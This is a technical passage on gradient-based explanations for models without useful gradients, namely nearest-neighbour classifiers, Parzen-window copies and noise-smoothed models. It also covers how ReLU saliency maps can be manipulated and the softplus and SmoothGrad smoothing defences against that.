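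Merrill and colleagues extend the theory to models with jumps, as long as each boundary is perpendicular to a feature's axis, as in a tree. They prove that their method is the only one that satisfies an enlarged set of axioms. Under one of the added axioms, credit must not depend on the model's outputs away from the path. Shapley values violate this axiom because they use the outputs at $(0.8,\,0)$ and $(0,\,0.7)$, which are both rejections. Anyone who thinks these rejections help explain the approval has no reason to accept the axiom or the resulting attribution of $(0,\,1)$.

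## Nearest neighbours on the iris data: gradients for a model that has none

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and labels a new input by a vote among the $k$ closest ones. With $k=4$, a class's share of the vote can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. The share can change only where one example replaces another among the closest four, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, as in a decision tree.

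*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that, for trees, a gradient explanation adds no information to the prediction. Trees that match both the prediction and the gradient at an input $x$ can fit random labels on other inputs as well as trees that match only the prediction. The gradient only shows that no split passes exactly through $x$, and a split that does can be moved slightly without changing any prediction on a finite sample.

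There are two ways to get a useful gradient anyway. One is to fit a differentiable copy to the classifier's outputs and differentiate the copy. The other is to average the classifier's output over random noise, which makes even a step function smooth.

### The gradient of a class probability

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, took the first route seven years before LIME appeared. For a classifier $g$ that assigns the label $g(x_0)$ to an input $x_0$, they define the explanation as

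$$\zeta(x_0)=\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,P\big(Y\neq g(x_0)\mid X=x\big)\Big|_{x=x_0},$$

the gradient of the probability that the input belongs to some other class. A positive entry means that raising the feature makes the assigned label less likely. The definition strictly applies to an ideal classifier that knows the true class probabilities, and it assumes that these probabilities are differentiable.

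No copy is necessary for trained classifiers that already output a smooth probability. Baehrens and colleagues trained one such model, a Gaussian process classifier, to predict whether chemical compounds cause mutations. They trained it on 2,000 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. On the 4,512 test compounds, nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations had mostly positive gradients, and all five substructures known to counteract mutations had mostly negative ones. The gradients also showed that epoxides raised the predicted risk for most compounds but not for steroids, which chemists already knew to be immune to their effect.

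Other classifiers output a smooth score that is not a probability, and its gradient can point the wrong way. Baehrens and colleagues illustrate this with a support vector machine trained on two clusters on a line, one per class. Its score tends to zero far from the data. If the positive cluster is on the right, the score falls as $x$ increases beyond it, so someone reading the gradient would conclude that the negative class lies further right, when it actually lies to the left. Their Gaussian process has a milder form of this problem, because its probability returns to 0.5 far from the training data. The misleading gradients there are so short that they hardly affect a ranking of features by gradient size.

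### Building the copy

For classifiers that provide only labels, Baehrens and colleagues fit a *Parzen-window* classifier. It places a Gaussian bump on every training point and compares the total height of the bumps from each class.

The first step is to run $g$ on the training points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and record the labels it assigns, whether or not they are correct. Let $I_c$ be the set of points that $g$ labels $c$. The copy then estimates the probability of class $c$ as

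$$\hat p_\sigma(c\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in I_c}k_\sigma(x-x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}k_\sigma(x-x_i)},\qquad k_\sigma(z)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|z\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The width $\sigma$ sets how far each training point's influence reaches. Baehrens and colleagues choose the width at which the copy's labels disagree least often with those of $g$. The last step is to differentiate. Their formula for the explanation of an input $z$ simplifies to

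$$\hat\zeta(z)=\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{\sigma^2}\,\big(m_{\text{other}}-m_{\text{own}}\big).$$

Here $\hat p$ is the copy's probability for the label that $g$ gave to $z$. The vector $m_{\text{own}}$ is the average of the training points with that label, and $m_{\text{other}}$ is the average of the remaining training points. Both averages are weighted by the bumps, so points near $z$ count most. The explanation therefore points from nearby examples of the input's own class towards nearby examples of the other classes. It uses the label from $g$ even where the copy disagrees, which keeps the signs consistent with the classifier's decision.

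### What the vectors showed about iris petals

The iris dataset records the length and width of the sepals and petals of 150 flowers from three species. Baehrens and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour classifier to separate *Iris versicolor* from the other two species, *setosa* and *virginica*. They used 100 flowers for training and 50 for testing, and chose $k=4$ by cross-validation on the training flowers. The classifier misclassified 3 training flowers (3%) and 4 test flowers (8%). The best copy had a width of 0.26 standard deviations of each feature and an error of 3%.

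Petal length and width together mattered more than sepal size. The explanations differed between the two species that share a class: smaller petals distinguish a *setosa* from a *versicolor*, while larger petals distinguish a *virginica* from it. A single importance score for the whole dataset could not express this difference, and averaging the signed vectors over the class would partly cancel it.

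The explanation depends strongly on the copy's width. Suppose the nearest training flower with the same label is 0.5 away, the nearest with the other label is 1 away, and the rest are too far away to count. At width 0.26, the factor $\hat p(1-\hat p)/\sigma^2$ is about 0.06. At width 0.1 it is about $5\times10^{-15}$, so the explanation is practically a zero vector. Baehrens and colleagues warn that flat regions yield no meaningful gradient, and they suggest larger widths to capture the classifier's coarse structure.

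But a very large width gives wrong directions. All training points then get nearly equal weight, so $m_{\text{own}}$ and $m_{\text{other}}$ become the overall class averages. Every *setosa* and every *virginica* would get the same vector, although *setosa* needs larger petals to resemble *versicolor* and *virginica* needs smaller ones.

A gradient can also be zero where the probability of a class is highest. In another example from Baehrens and colleagues, this happens at the centre of a cluster of one class that sits between two clusters of the other. They propose using the Hessian instead. Its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the direction in which the classification changes fastest, but without a sign, because moving either way has the same effect. *Versicolor* is in a similar position, since its petals are between those of the other two species in size.

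### How much a copy's agreement proves

Baehrens and colleagues also used the method on 16 × 16 pixel images, to explain a support vector machine that distinguished handwritten twos from eights. The copy classified only 2% of the test digits differently from the original. For some twos, the vectors marked exactly the strokes that would complete an eight. The vectors were less distinct on test digits than on training digits, and following the vector away from an eight did not always produce a two.

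Agreement on labels is weak evidence about gradients. The sigmoid $s(k(x-0.5))$ assigns the same labels as a step at 0.5, whatever its steepness $k$, but its slope at $x=0.8$ is 0.45 for $k=10$ and about $10^{-11}$ for $k=100$. Baehrens and colleagues point out that their method, by contrast, gives exactly the same explanations for classifiers that agree on all labels, even if one is nearly certain and the other is nearly undecided. More data can help the copy match the labels, because $g$ can label any number of new points, but fitting the copy in high dimensions still takes care.

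Newer copies are more flexible. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces LIME's linear model with a tree that has smooth transitions instead of hard splits, and uses the tree's gradient as the explanation. On a wine dataset, softening the splits of an existing tree distorted its decision regions, and the tree needed further training to regain a good local fit. IISc's *Opening the Black Box without Gradients* describes DAX, which trains a "student" network to imitate a black box near one input. A second network, trained jointly with the student, learns which parts of the image or sound preserve the black box's decision. Both methods explain the black box through a fitted model, so their explanations can only be as good as the fit.

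### Averaging the model over noise

The second route fits nothing. It replaces $f$ with its average output over Gaussian noise around the input:

$$f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\int f(u)\,p(u-x)\,du,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I),$$

where $p$ is the density of the noise. In the integral, $x$ appears only inside $p$, so differentiating with respect to $x$ never requires a derivative of $f$. For a Gaussian density,

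$$\nabla_x\,p(u-x)=\frac{u-x}{\sigma^2}\,p(u-x).$$

Substituting this into the integral and writing $\varepsilon=u-x$ gives

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\,f(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

The right-hand side uses only the outputs of $f$. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) shows that moving the derivative inside the integral is valid if $f(x+\varepsilon)^2$ has a finite average. Every classifier with bounded scores meets this condition, including nearest neighbours and decision trees. Some mathematical guarantees for attribution maps rely on the same averaging.

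Take the step function that is 1 above 0.5 and 0 below, at the input $x=0.8$. Its smoothed version is the probability that a noisy copy of the input stays above 0.5, and the slope is

$$f_\sigma'(0.8)=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{0.3^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

| Noise $\sigma$ | Slope at 0.8 | Noisy copies that fall below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 7% |
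| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.0000001 | one in a billion |

The slope is largest when $\sigma$ equals the distance to the threshold, here 0.3. With much less noise, almost no copies cross the threshold, and the explanation returns to zero, as with the original step.

If the slope were estimated from 1,000 random queries at $\sigma=0.05$, the queries would almost certainly all return 1. The estimate would then be the average noise divided by $\sigma^2$, which is typically about 0.6 from zero even though the true slope is 0.0000001. Subtracting $f(x)$ from every output fixes this. The estimate becomes exactly 0 when no output changes, and its expected value stays the same because the noise has mean zero.

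### When SmoothGrad and continuous LIME agree

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, use the same mathematics to connect SmoothGrad with C-LIME, their continuous version of LIME, which fits a straight line or plane to the model's outputs on noisy copies of the input. They prove that both have the same expected explanation:

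$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[\nabla f(a)\big]=\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(a,f(a)\big),\qquad a\sim\mathcal N(x,\Sigma).$$

The right-hand side is the least-squares solution. With one feature, it is the slope of the regression line, which is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. The left-hand side is SmoothGrad, and the two sides are equal by Stein's lemma, a theorem about Gaussian variables.

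The result requires continuous features, and both methods must use the same Gaussian noise centred on the input. C-LIME must also weight all samples equally and fit its linear model without a penalty. Agarwal and colleagues show that a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on squared coefficients changes $\Sigma^{-1}$ to $(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}$, which breaks the equality. The theorem therefore does not cover ordinary LIME, which switches features on or off and weights samples by distance.

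The theorem's equality between SmoothGrad and C-LIME also requires a function without jumps, such as a ReLU network, but the theorem omits this condition. Agarwal and colleagues state it for any function, and they state Stein's lemma for functions whose partial derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size. A step function meets the lemma's conditions, since its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump. But at $x=0.8$ with $\sigma=0.2$, SmoothGrad averages those zeros and gives 0, whereas C-LIME gives 0.65. When a function has jumps, the average of its gradients differs from the gradient of its average, and only C-LIME recovers the latter.

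Agarwal and colleagues tested the agreement between SmoothGrad and C-LIME on small neural networks with smooth units, so jumps did not arise. They used a simulated dataset with 2 features, one on the bankruptcy of Polish companies with 15, and one on online shopping with 11. The average distance between the two explanations shrank as the number of samples grew, and they agreed closely after about 100 samples. The theory allows for much slower convergence. For SmoothGrad, the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of features. C-LIME's bound has an additional factor equal to the number of features, which matters little with 15 features but much more for an image, which can have 150,000.

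### The price in queries

The number of extra queries needed without gradients is easiest to see in a linear model whose $d$ weights all equal $w$. Once $f(x)$ is subtracted, a single noisy query estimates each weight with variance $(d+1)w^2$, because the effects of all the other features add noise. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of $w$ takes $100(d+1)$ queries, whereas changing one feature at a time would recover the weights exactly with $d+1$. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the noisy estimate needs about 15 million queries, compared with about 150,000 for changing one feature at a time.

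Perturbing fewer features at once reduces this interference. *Position* (2026), a paper on optimisation without derivatives, notes that the variance of such estimates is proportional to the number of perturbed parameters. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, apply the idea to images by adding noise only inside a randomly placed rectangle. If each pixel has probability $q$ of falling inside, dividing by $q$ corrects the average. They prove that this lowers the variance when each pixel receives noise as often as it would if the whole image were perturbed, which takes $1/q$ times as many queries. They also applied their method to GPT-Vision, which outputs text, by converting changes in the text into a numerical distance.

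Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, estimate Integrated Gradients in the same way. Their method, GEEX, picks a random point on the path from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ for each query and adds noise there. With Gaussian noise, the attribution is

$$\phi_i\approx\frac{x_i-x_i'}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}f\big(x'+\alpha_k(x-x')+\varepsilon_k\big)\,\varepsilon_{k,i}.$$

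GEEX spreads its queries along the whole path and combines information from neighbouring points, so it doesn't need an accurate gradient estimate at any one of them. It also uses each noise pattern with both signs, which reduces the variance.

Cai and Wunder allowed 5,000 queries per explanation for every method that uses only the model's outputs. They replaced pixels with baseline values in order of their attribution scores and measured the average relative drop in the classifier's confidence. A larger drop means the attribution ranked influential pixels earlier. RISE, one of the competing methods, scores pixels by the model's output under random masks.

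| Method | Access | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | gradients | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
| GEEX | outputs | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 |
| RISE | outputs | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.766 |
| LIME | outputs | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.693 |
| Random order | none | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 |

GEEX matches Integrated Gradients on the two datasets of 28 × 28 greyscale images. On ImageNet, where each input has about 268,000 values, 5,000 queries leave too much noise, and GEEX's score approaches that of Integrated Gradients only as the number of queries grows. To reduce the noise, Cai and Wunder blur the random patterns so that neighbouring pixels change together. They acknowledge that the blurring breaks the independence the estimator assumes, and recommend it only for large inputs.

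The test's scores depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. When random values replaced the deleted ImageNet pixels, GEEX scored 0.906 and Integrated Gradients 0.916, but deleting pixels in random order scored 0.743. Under baseline replacement, SmoothGrad scored only 0.378 despite using the true gradients, and an estimated plain gradient scored 0.381, both below random order. Cai and Wunder attribute this to saturation, where the output no longer responds to small changes in features that matter.

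Other recent estimators change what they perturb. Cai, Ardoin and Wunder (2025), in *GEFA*, estimate gradients in a proxy space, which extends the approach from images to any type of input and gives unbiased estimates of Shapley values. Shapley values can also be computed from the derivatives of the multilinear extension. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, argue that ordinary gradients point away from realistic images. They therefore use a diffusion model, an image generator, to estimate the gradient from the explained model's outputs and project it onto the data manifold, the small part of the input space that contains realistic images.

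### A gradient of a different function

All these methods produce gradient explanations for any model that someone can query, but they take the gradient of a different function. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes input noise as one of several ways to build a smooth surrogate for a model. Replacing ReLUs with softplus units also creates a different function, but requires access to the network.

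The lending rule from the previous section shows how much the scores depend on the surrogate, even when the rule itself stays the same. At income 0.8 and savings 0.7, the original gradient is $(0,0)$. Noise of 0.2 changes it to $(0.54,\,1.13)$, so savings get about twice the score of income. With noise of 1, the two scores are nearly equal, at 0.22 and 0.24. With noise of 0.05, they are 0.0000001 and 0.003, so savings account for almost all of the total.

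GEEX has the same dependence, although Cai and Wunder state that its scores sum to the original model's change in output. With Gaussian noise, the expected scores are the Integrated Gradients of $f_\sigma$, so they sum to the change in $f_\sigma$. For the lending rule with reference $(0,0)$ and noise of 0.2, the expected scores are about $(0.35,\,0.44)$ and sum to 0.79, while the rule's output changes by 1.

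According to the smoothed gradient, lowering the applicant's savings by 0.01 reduces the score by about 0.011, but the actual decision stays the same until savings fall to 0.5. The smoothed gradient is useful if the measurements are uncertain by about $\sigma$, or if the question is how approval rates vary among similar applicants. It gives the wrong answer if the question is whether this applicant could have saved slightly less and still been approved. Sarpong and Commey argue that studies should report the assumptions behind an attribution along with its scores, including the distribution of the perturbations. For a smoothed gradient, that means reporting $\sigma$, because otherwise readers can't tell which function the scores explain.

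## ReLU image classifiers: unstable gradients and softplus smoothing

A decision tree has no informative gradient, but a ReLU network has a gradient at almost every input. That is enough to compute a gradient explanation, but not enough to keep it stable. The larger of two numbers shows why. A single ReLU can compute it:

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2.$$

At $(0.51,\,0.50)$ the output equals $x_1$, so the gradient is $(1,0)$ and the explanation attributes the output entirely to the first feature. The attribution shifts entirely to the second feature at $(0.50,\,0.51)$, where the gradient is $(0,1)$, even though the points are only 0.014 apart and the output is 0.51 at both.

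The gradients are still $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ when the points are as close as $(0.5001,\,0.5)$ and $(0.5,\,0.5001)$. The function lacks a gradient only on the line $x_1=x_2$, which has zero area, but the gradient jumps by the same amount wherever an input crosses that line. Differentiability almost everywhere therefore does not limit how much the gradient can differ between neighbouring inputs.

### How close the kinks are

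These jumps would matter little if real images were far from any kink. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) measured this distance in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*. Inside a linear region, the value $z_j$ that enters each ReLU is a linear function of the input, so the unit switches on or off at a distance of $|z_j|/\|\nabla z_j\|$. The smallest of these distances over all units is the distance to the region's nearest border.

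For a four-layer network that classified handwritten digits with 98% accuracy, the median distance was 0.0006. For the median image, changing one well-chosen pixel by 0.0053 was enough to leave the region. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is little more than one grey level out of 255. The 10,000 test images were in 10,000 different regions, so no two had the same gradients.

Crossing one border flips only one unit, which may barely change the gradient, so short distances alone don't prove that explanations are unstable. In an example limited to one pixel of one image, Smilkov and colleagues tracked the pixel's derivatives as they gradually changed the image into a version that a person couldn't tell from the original. The derivatives varied widely relative to the largest derivative in the image, although the classifier was right at every step.

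### The first measurements of fragile maps

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that a SqueezeNet classifier labelled correctly. Randomly raising or lowering every pixel value by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, left less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. Changes chosen to disturb the map of pixel scores had a much larger effect, without changing the label or greatly changing the classifier's confidence. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

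The overlap figure makes random noise look more damaging than it was. Noise reshuffled the scores locally but did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. The chosen changes did alter that shape substantially, for example by moving the high scores in a photograph of a trailer truck from the truck to a cloud above it.

Ghorbani and colleagues blame the large number of pixels, along with nonlinearity. They analyse a model with one nonlinear unit, $f(x)=g(w\cdot x)$. If each pixel changes by at most $\epsilon$, each entry of the gradient changes, to first order, by a relative amount of at most

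$$\epsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\left|\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\right|,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If $w$ has length 1 and all $d$ weights are equal, that sum is $\sqrt d$. It is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image of 32 × 32 pixels and about 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. This fits the experiments, in which CIFAR-10 maps were more robust than ImageNet maps.

But the single-unit model can't explain why a heatmap changes shape. Its gradient always points along $w$, so every score grows or shrinks by the same factor and the heatmap looks the same after normalisation. The shape can change only if the gradient can vary between at least two directions, such as those of the two features in the maximum.

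Ghorbani and colleagues also argue that their results do not mean the explanation methods are broken, since the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both inputs and that sensitivity differs between them. The maximum supports this view. At $(0.51,\,0.50)$ a very small change to $x_2$ has no effect, and at $(0.50,\,0.51)$ the same is true of $x_1$. Both explanations are correct, but a reader can't tell from either one that the other applies at a point 0.014 away.

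### Different maps for the same output

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues object in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) that Ghorbani and colleagues kept only the predicted class fixed. If the rest of the network's output changed substantially, a new map could accurately reflect that change. In their own experiment, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues kept the whole output almost constant and still made the map closely resemble a target they had chosen in advance.

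The experiments tested six explanation methods on the same 100 images, using VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The methods were the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients during backpropagation) and pattern attribution (which multiplies the network's weights by learned patterns before backpropagation). The target was the explanation map of another randomly selected image.

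All six methods produced maps that closely resembled their targets, while the images looked almost unchanged. Every image kept its classification, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was around 0.001. Dombrowski and colleagues found similar results for ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, and on CIFAR-10. One heatmap displayed a sentence stating that the explanation was manipulated.

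A defence against this has to limit max-sensitivity, but only over inputs with the same output:

$$M_\epsilon(x)=\max\big\{\|\phi(f,y)-\phi(f,x)\|\,:\ \|y-x\|\le\epsilon,\ f(y)=f(x)\big\}.$$

If $M_\epsilon(x)$ is smaller than the distance from the original map to every misleading map, no input change of size $\epsilon$ that keeps the output constant can produce a misleading map. For the maximum function at the input $(0.51,\,0.50)$, $M_\epsilon$ reaches $\sqrt2$ once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.01.

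Dombrowski and colleagues hold the output fixed because some small changes to an image greatly alter the prediction, and in those cases the explanation should change too.

### Curvature limits the change

Dombrowski and colleagues derive a bound from the geometry of the surface $S$ of all inputs with the same output. The output is constant along $S$, so the gradient is perpendicular to $S$. The gradient's direction can therefore change along $S$ only where $S$ bends.

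The inputs whose maximum is 0.51 form two straight lines that meet at a right angle at $(0.51,\,0.51)$. The gradient turns by 90 degrees at this corner, where the curvature is infinite.

The bound applies to the normalised gradient,

$$n(x)=\frac{\nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|},$$

which keeps the relative sizes of the scores but not their overall scale. Curvature measures how fast $n$ turns per unit of distance along the surface. A circle of radius $r$, for example, has curvature $1/r$. If $|\lambda_{\max}|$ is the largest curvature in any direction along the surface near two inputs $p$ and $q$, and $d_S(p,q)$ is the length of the shortest path between them on $S$, then

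$$\|n(p)-n(q)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\;d_S(p,q).$$

The next step connects curvature to the Hessian $H$. For a unit vector $u$ along the surface, the curvature has size

$$\frac{|u^\top H u|}{\|\nabla f\|}.$$

Sharp bends therefore come from large second derivatives or small gradients. Dombrowski and colleagues assume that the gradient's length is at least some positive number $c$ throughout the neighbourhood, so they only need to limit the second derivatives.

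A ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, so the theorem covers networks with softplus units instead:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big).$$

The slope of softplus is the sigmoid $s(\beta z)$, which lies between 0 and 1. Its second derivative is $\beta\,s(\beta z)\,(1-s(\beta z))$, which never exceeds $\beta/4$. When the chain rule differentiates a deep network twice, each term of the result contains one second derivative, and its other factors are weights and slopes. Every term is therefore at most $\beta$ times a number that depends only on the weights. Adding the terms and dividing by $c$ gives the theorem:

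$$\|n(p)-n(q)\|\le\beta\,C\,d_S(p,q).$$

Halving $\beta$ halves the bound if $C$ stays the same. But $C$ can change too, because it contains $1/c$ and smoothing can shrink the gradients.

The bound is easy to check on the maximum. Replacing the ReLU with softplus rounds the corner into a curve whose largest curvature is $\beta/\sqrt2$. The points $(0.51,\,0.50)$ and $(0.50,\,0.51)$ are $0.01\sqrt2$ apart, so for small $\beta$ the bound is about $0.01\beta$. At $\beta=1$ the bound is about 0.01, which matches the actual change in the normalised gradient. At $\beta=1000$ the bound exceeds 10, which is uninformative because two vectors of length 1 can never differ by more than 2.

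For deep networks, the constant is usually far too large to guarantee anything. It contains products of the norms of the weight matrices, most of them squared. In a 16-layer network where every matrix has norm 10, the weights alone contribute more than $10^{32}$. The distance along the surface can also be much longer than the straight-line distance between two images. VGG-16 also contains max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several values. Replacing only the ReLUs with softplus leaves the kinks in these layers, so the proof doesn't cover them. The theorem gives a reason to expect a smaller $\beta$ to help, but it does not certify any particular map.

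### Explaining a softplus copy

$\beta$-smoothing, the defence that follows from the theorem, uses the original network for predictions but computes explanations from a copy with the same weights and softplus units instead of ReLUs. The network doesn't need retraining, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that a $\beta$ of around 1 works well in practice.

For the maximum, the copy is

$$f_\beta(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_1-x_2)+x_2,$$

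and its gradient is $\big(s(\beta(x_1-x_2)),\ 1-s(\beta(x_1-x_2))\big)$.

| $\beta$ | Gradient at (0.51, 0.50) | Gradient at (0.50, 0.51) | Copy's output at both | Gradient at (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.20 | (0.69, 0.31) |
| 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.57 | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.51 | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 1000 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.51 | (1.00, 0.00) |

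With $\beta=1$, the two nearby points get practically the same explanation. Giving each feature half the credit is sensible there because they are almost tied. But the copy outputs about 1.20 where the model outputs 0.51. This gap shrinks from 0.69 near the tie to 0.37 at $(0.9,\,0.1)$, so the copy's slopes also differ from the model's.

At $(0.9,\,0.1)$, the copy with $\beta=1$ gives the second feature 31% of the credit, even though that feature has no effect in the real model until it rises from 0.1 to 0.9. A copy with $\beta=10$ does better in both cases. It splits the credit almost equally near the tie and gives the first feature nearly all of it at $(0.9,\,0.1)$. Softplus blurs differences smaller than roughly $1/\beta$, so the right $\beta$ depends on the scale of the units' inputs, and the value of 1 that suits VGG-16 may not suit another network.

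Very small values of $\beta$ make the method robust in a trivial way. For a network of linear layers and ReLUs, replacing the ReLUs with softplus units gives the same gradient as using softplus units with $\beta = 1$ and multiplying the input and all the bias terms by $\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the scaled images all approach the same blank input, so they all get the same heatmap, which is $(1/2,\,1/2)$ in the example.

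### The link to SmoothGrad

For one unit, smoothing the ReLU and averaging over noisy inputs are the same operation. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for positive values and 0 for negative ones. If random noise shifts the value $z$, the average slope is the probability that the shifted value is positive. For noise with density

$$p_\beta(\varepsilon)=\frac{\beta}{\big(e^{\beta\varepsilon/2}+e^{-\beta\varepsilon/2}\big)^2},$$

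this probability is exactly $s(\beta z)$, the slope of softplus. The density has a bell shape close to that of a Gaussian with standard deviation $1.7/\beta$.

Dombrowski and colleagues extend this to a network with one unit and many inputs, $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$. They state that the SmoothGrad average with this noise equals the gradient of

$$\mathrm{softplus}_{\beta/\|w\|}(w\cdot x).$$

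Dividing by $\|w\|$ is necessary because larger weights amplify the noise. The equality is exact if the noise in the direction of $w$ has density $p_\beta$. The proof uses independent noise for each input feature, which generally gives this density only approximately.

The maximum has one ReLU with weights $(1,-1)$, so the link applies there too. SmoothGrad with a noise level of about 1.2 matches the copy with $\beta=1$. It gives about $(0.50,\,0.50)$ at both nearby points. The average output over the noisy inputs is about 1.20, which is the same mismatch with the model's output of 0.51.

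Deeper networks apply many nonlinear units in sequence, and the proof doesn't extend to them. Dombrowski and colleagues observed that the two methods still produce similar-looking maps. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, instead use the fact that SmoothGrad is the gradient of a noise-averaged model, whatever the architecture. If the output's absolute value never exceeds $F$, they prove that the SmoothGrad explanations $\phi$ of two inputs satisfy

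$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|\le\frac{2F}{\sigma^2}\,\|x-y\|.$$

Unlike the curvature theorem, this bound doesn't require information about the weights, but it is still weak for images. The averaged model's gradient can't be longer than about $0.8F/\sigma$, so two gradients never differ by more than $1.6F/\sigma$. The bound improves on that limit only for inputs closer than $0.8\sigma$, which is 0.08 for pixel values from 0 to 1 and noise of $\sigma = 0.1$. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by one level out of 255 moves it much farther, by 1.5.

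*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) still calls Gaussian smoothing the standard remedy for ReLU kinks. If the model's slope never exceeds $L$, the smoothed gradient's rate of change is at most on the order of $L/\sigma$. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the smoothed model approaches the original, but this bound grows without limit. Softplus has the same tradeoff, with $1/\beta$ in place of $\sigma$.

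### Tests of the smoothed maps

The simplest test takes images altered to manipulate the unsmoothed map and recomputes their maps with smoothing. As $\beta$ fell, the maps became less similar to the attacker's target and more similar to the original explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues saw the same effect when they increased the noise in SmoothGrad. In this test, however, the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

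They also ran an adaptive test, in which the manipulation targeted the smoothed explanation directly. The $\beta$-smoothed maps were much less similar to the targets than the plain gradient maps were. SmoothGrad was about as robust but much slower, because it needs a forward and backward pass for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50 in total, whereas $\beta$-smoothing needs only one. Smilkov and colleagues found little visible improvement in SmoothGrad maps beyond 50 copies.

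In the supplement, Dombrowski and colleagues report adaptive attacks on all six explanation methods with $\beta=0.8$. Smoothing made every method more robust, and the changes to the images were about as visible as before or slightly more visible. The comparison may overstate the gain. For five of the six methods, the attack ran for 200 or 500 optimisation steps on the smoothed map, compared with 500 or 1,500 on the unsmoothed map. A longer attack on the smoothed map might have come closer to the target.

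Wang and colleagues tested noise-based smoothing on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, again attacking each method directly. Explanations from SmoothGrad and a uniform-noise version changed less than those from the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on most measures. On 200 images, they also tested whether manipulations designed for the plain gradient carried over to other methods, and Integrated Gradients explanations changed more than those from either noise-based method. Smoothing therefore helped on more than one network, but neither set of experiments shows that a stronger attack would fail, and later tests with other kinds of input change exposed weaknesses.

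### Which network the smoothed map explains

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), one reviewer asked whether a map from a network with different activations still explains the original network. The reviewer also asked how the maps perform on tests of explanation quality, such as removing pixels in order of their scores.

In the final paper, Dombrowski and colleagues tested the maps on the whole ImageNet validation set by setting pixels to zero, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measuring the network's accuracy after each step. Accuracy fell faster with $\beta$-smoothed maps than with plain gradient maps, and about as fast as with SmoothGrad. Maps from the copy therefore ranked pixels by importance better than the original network's gradient did.

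That answers only part of the reviewer's question. Removing many pixels is a large change, and a blurred model can predict the effect of large changes better than the exact slope at one point does. For very small changes, the exact slope is right by definition. At $(0.51,\,0.50)$, the smoothed explanation $(0.50,\,0.50)$ predicts that raising the second feature by 0.001 raises the output by 0.0005, but the output does not change.

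*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* measures this mismatch with an *explanation gap*, the squared difference between the gradients of the model $f$ and its smooth surrogate $\tilde f$, added up over the data:

$$\mathcal G(f,\tilde f)=\int\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla\tilde f(x)\|^2\,dx.$$

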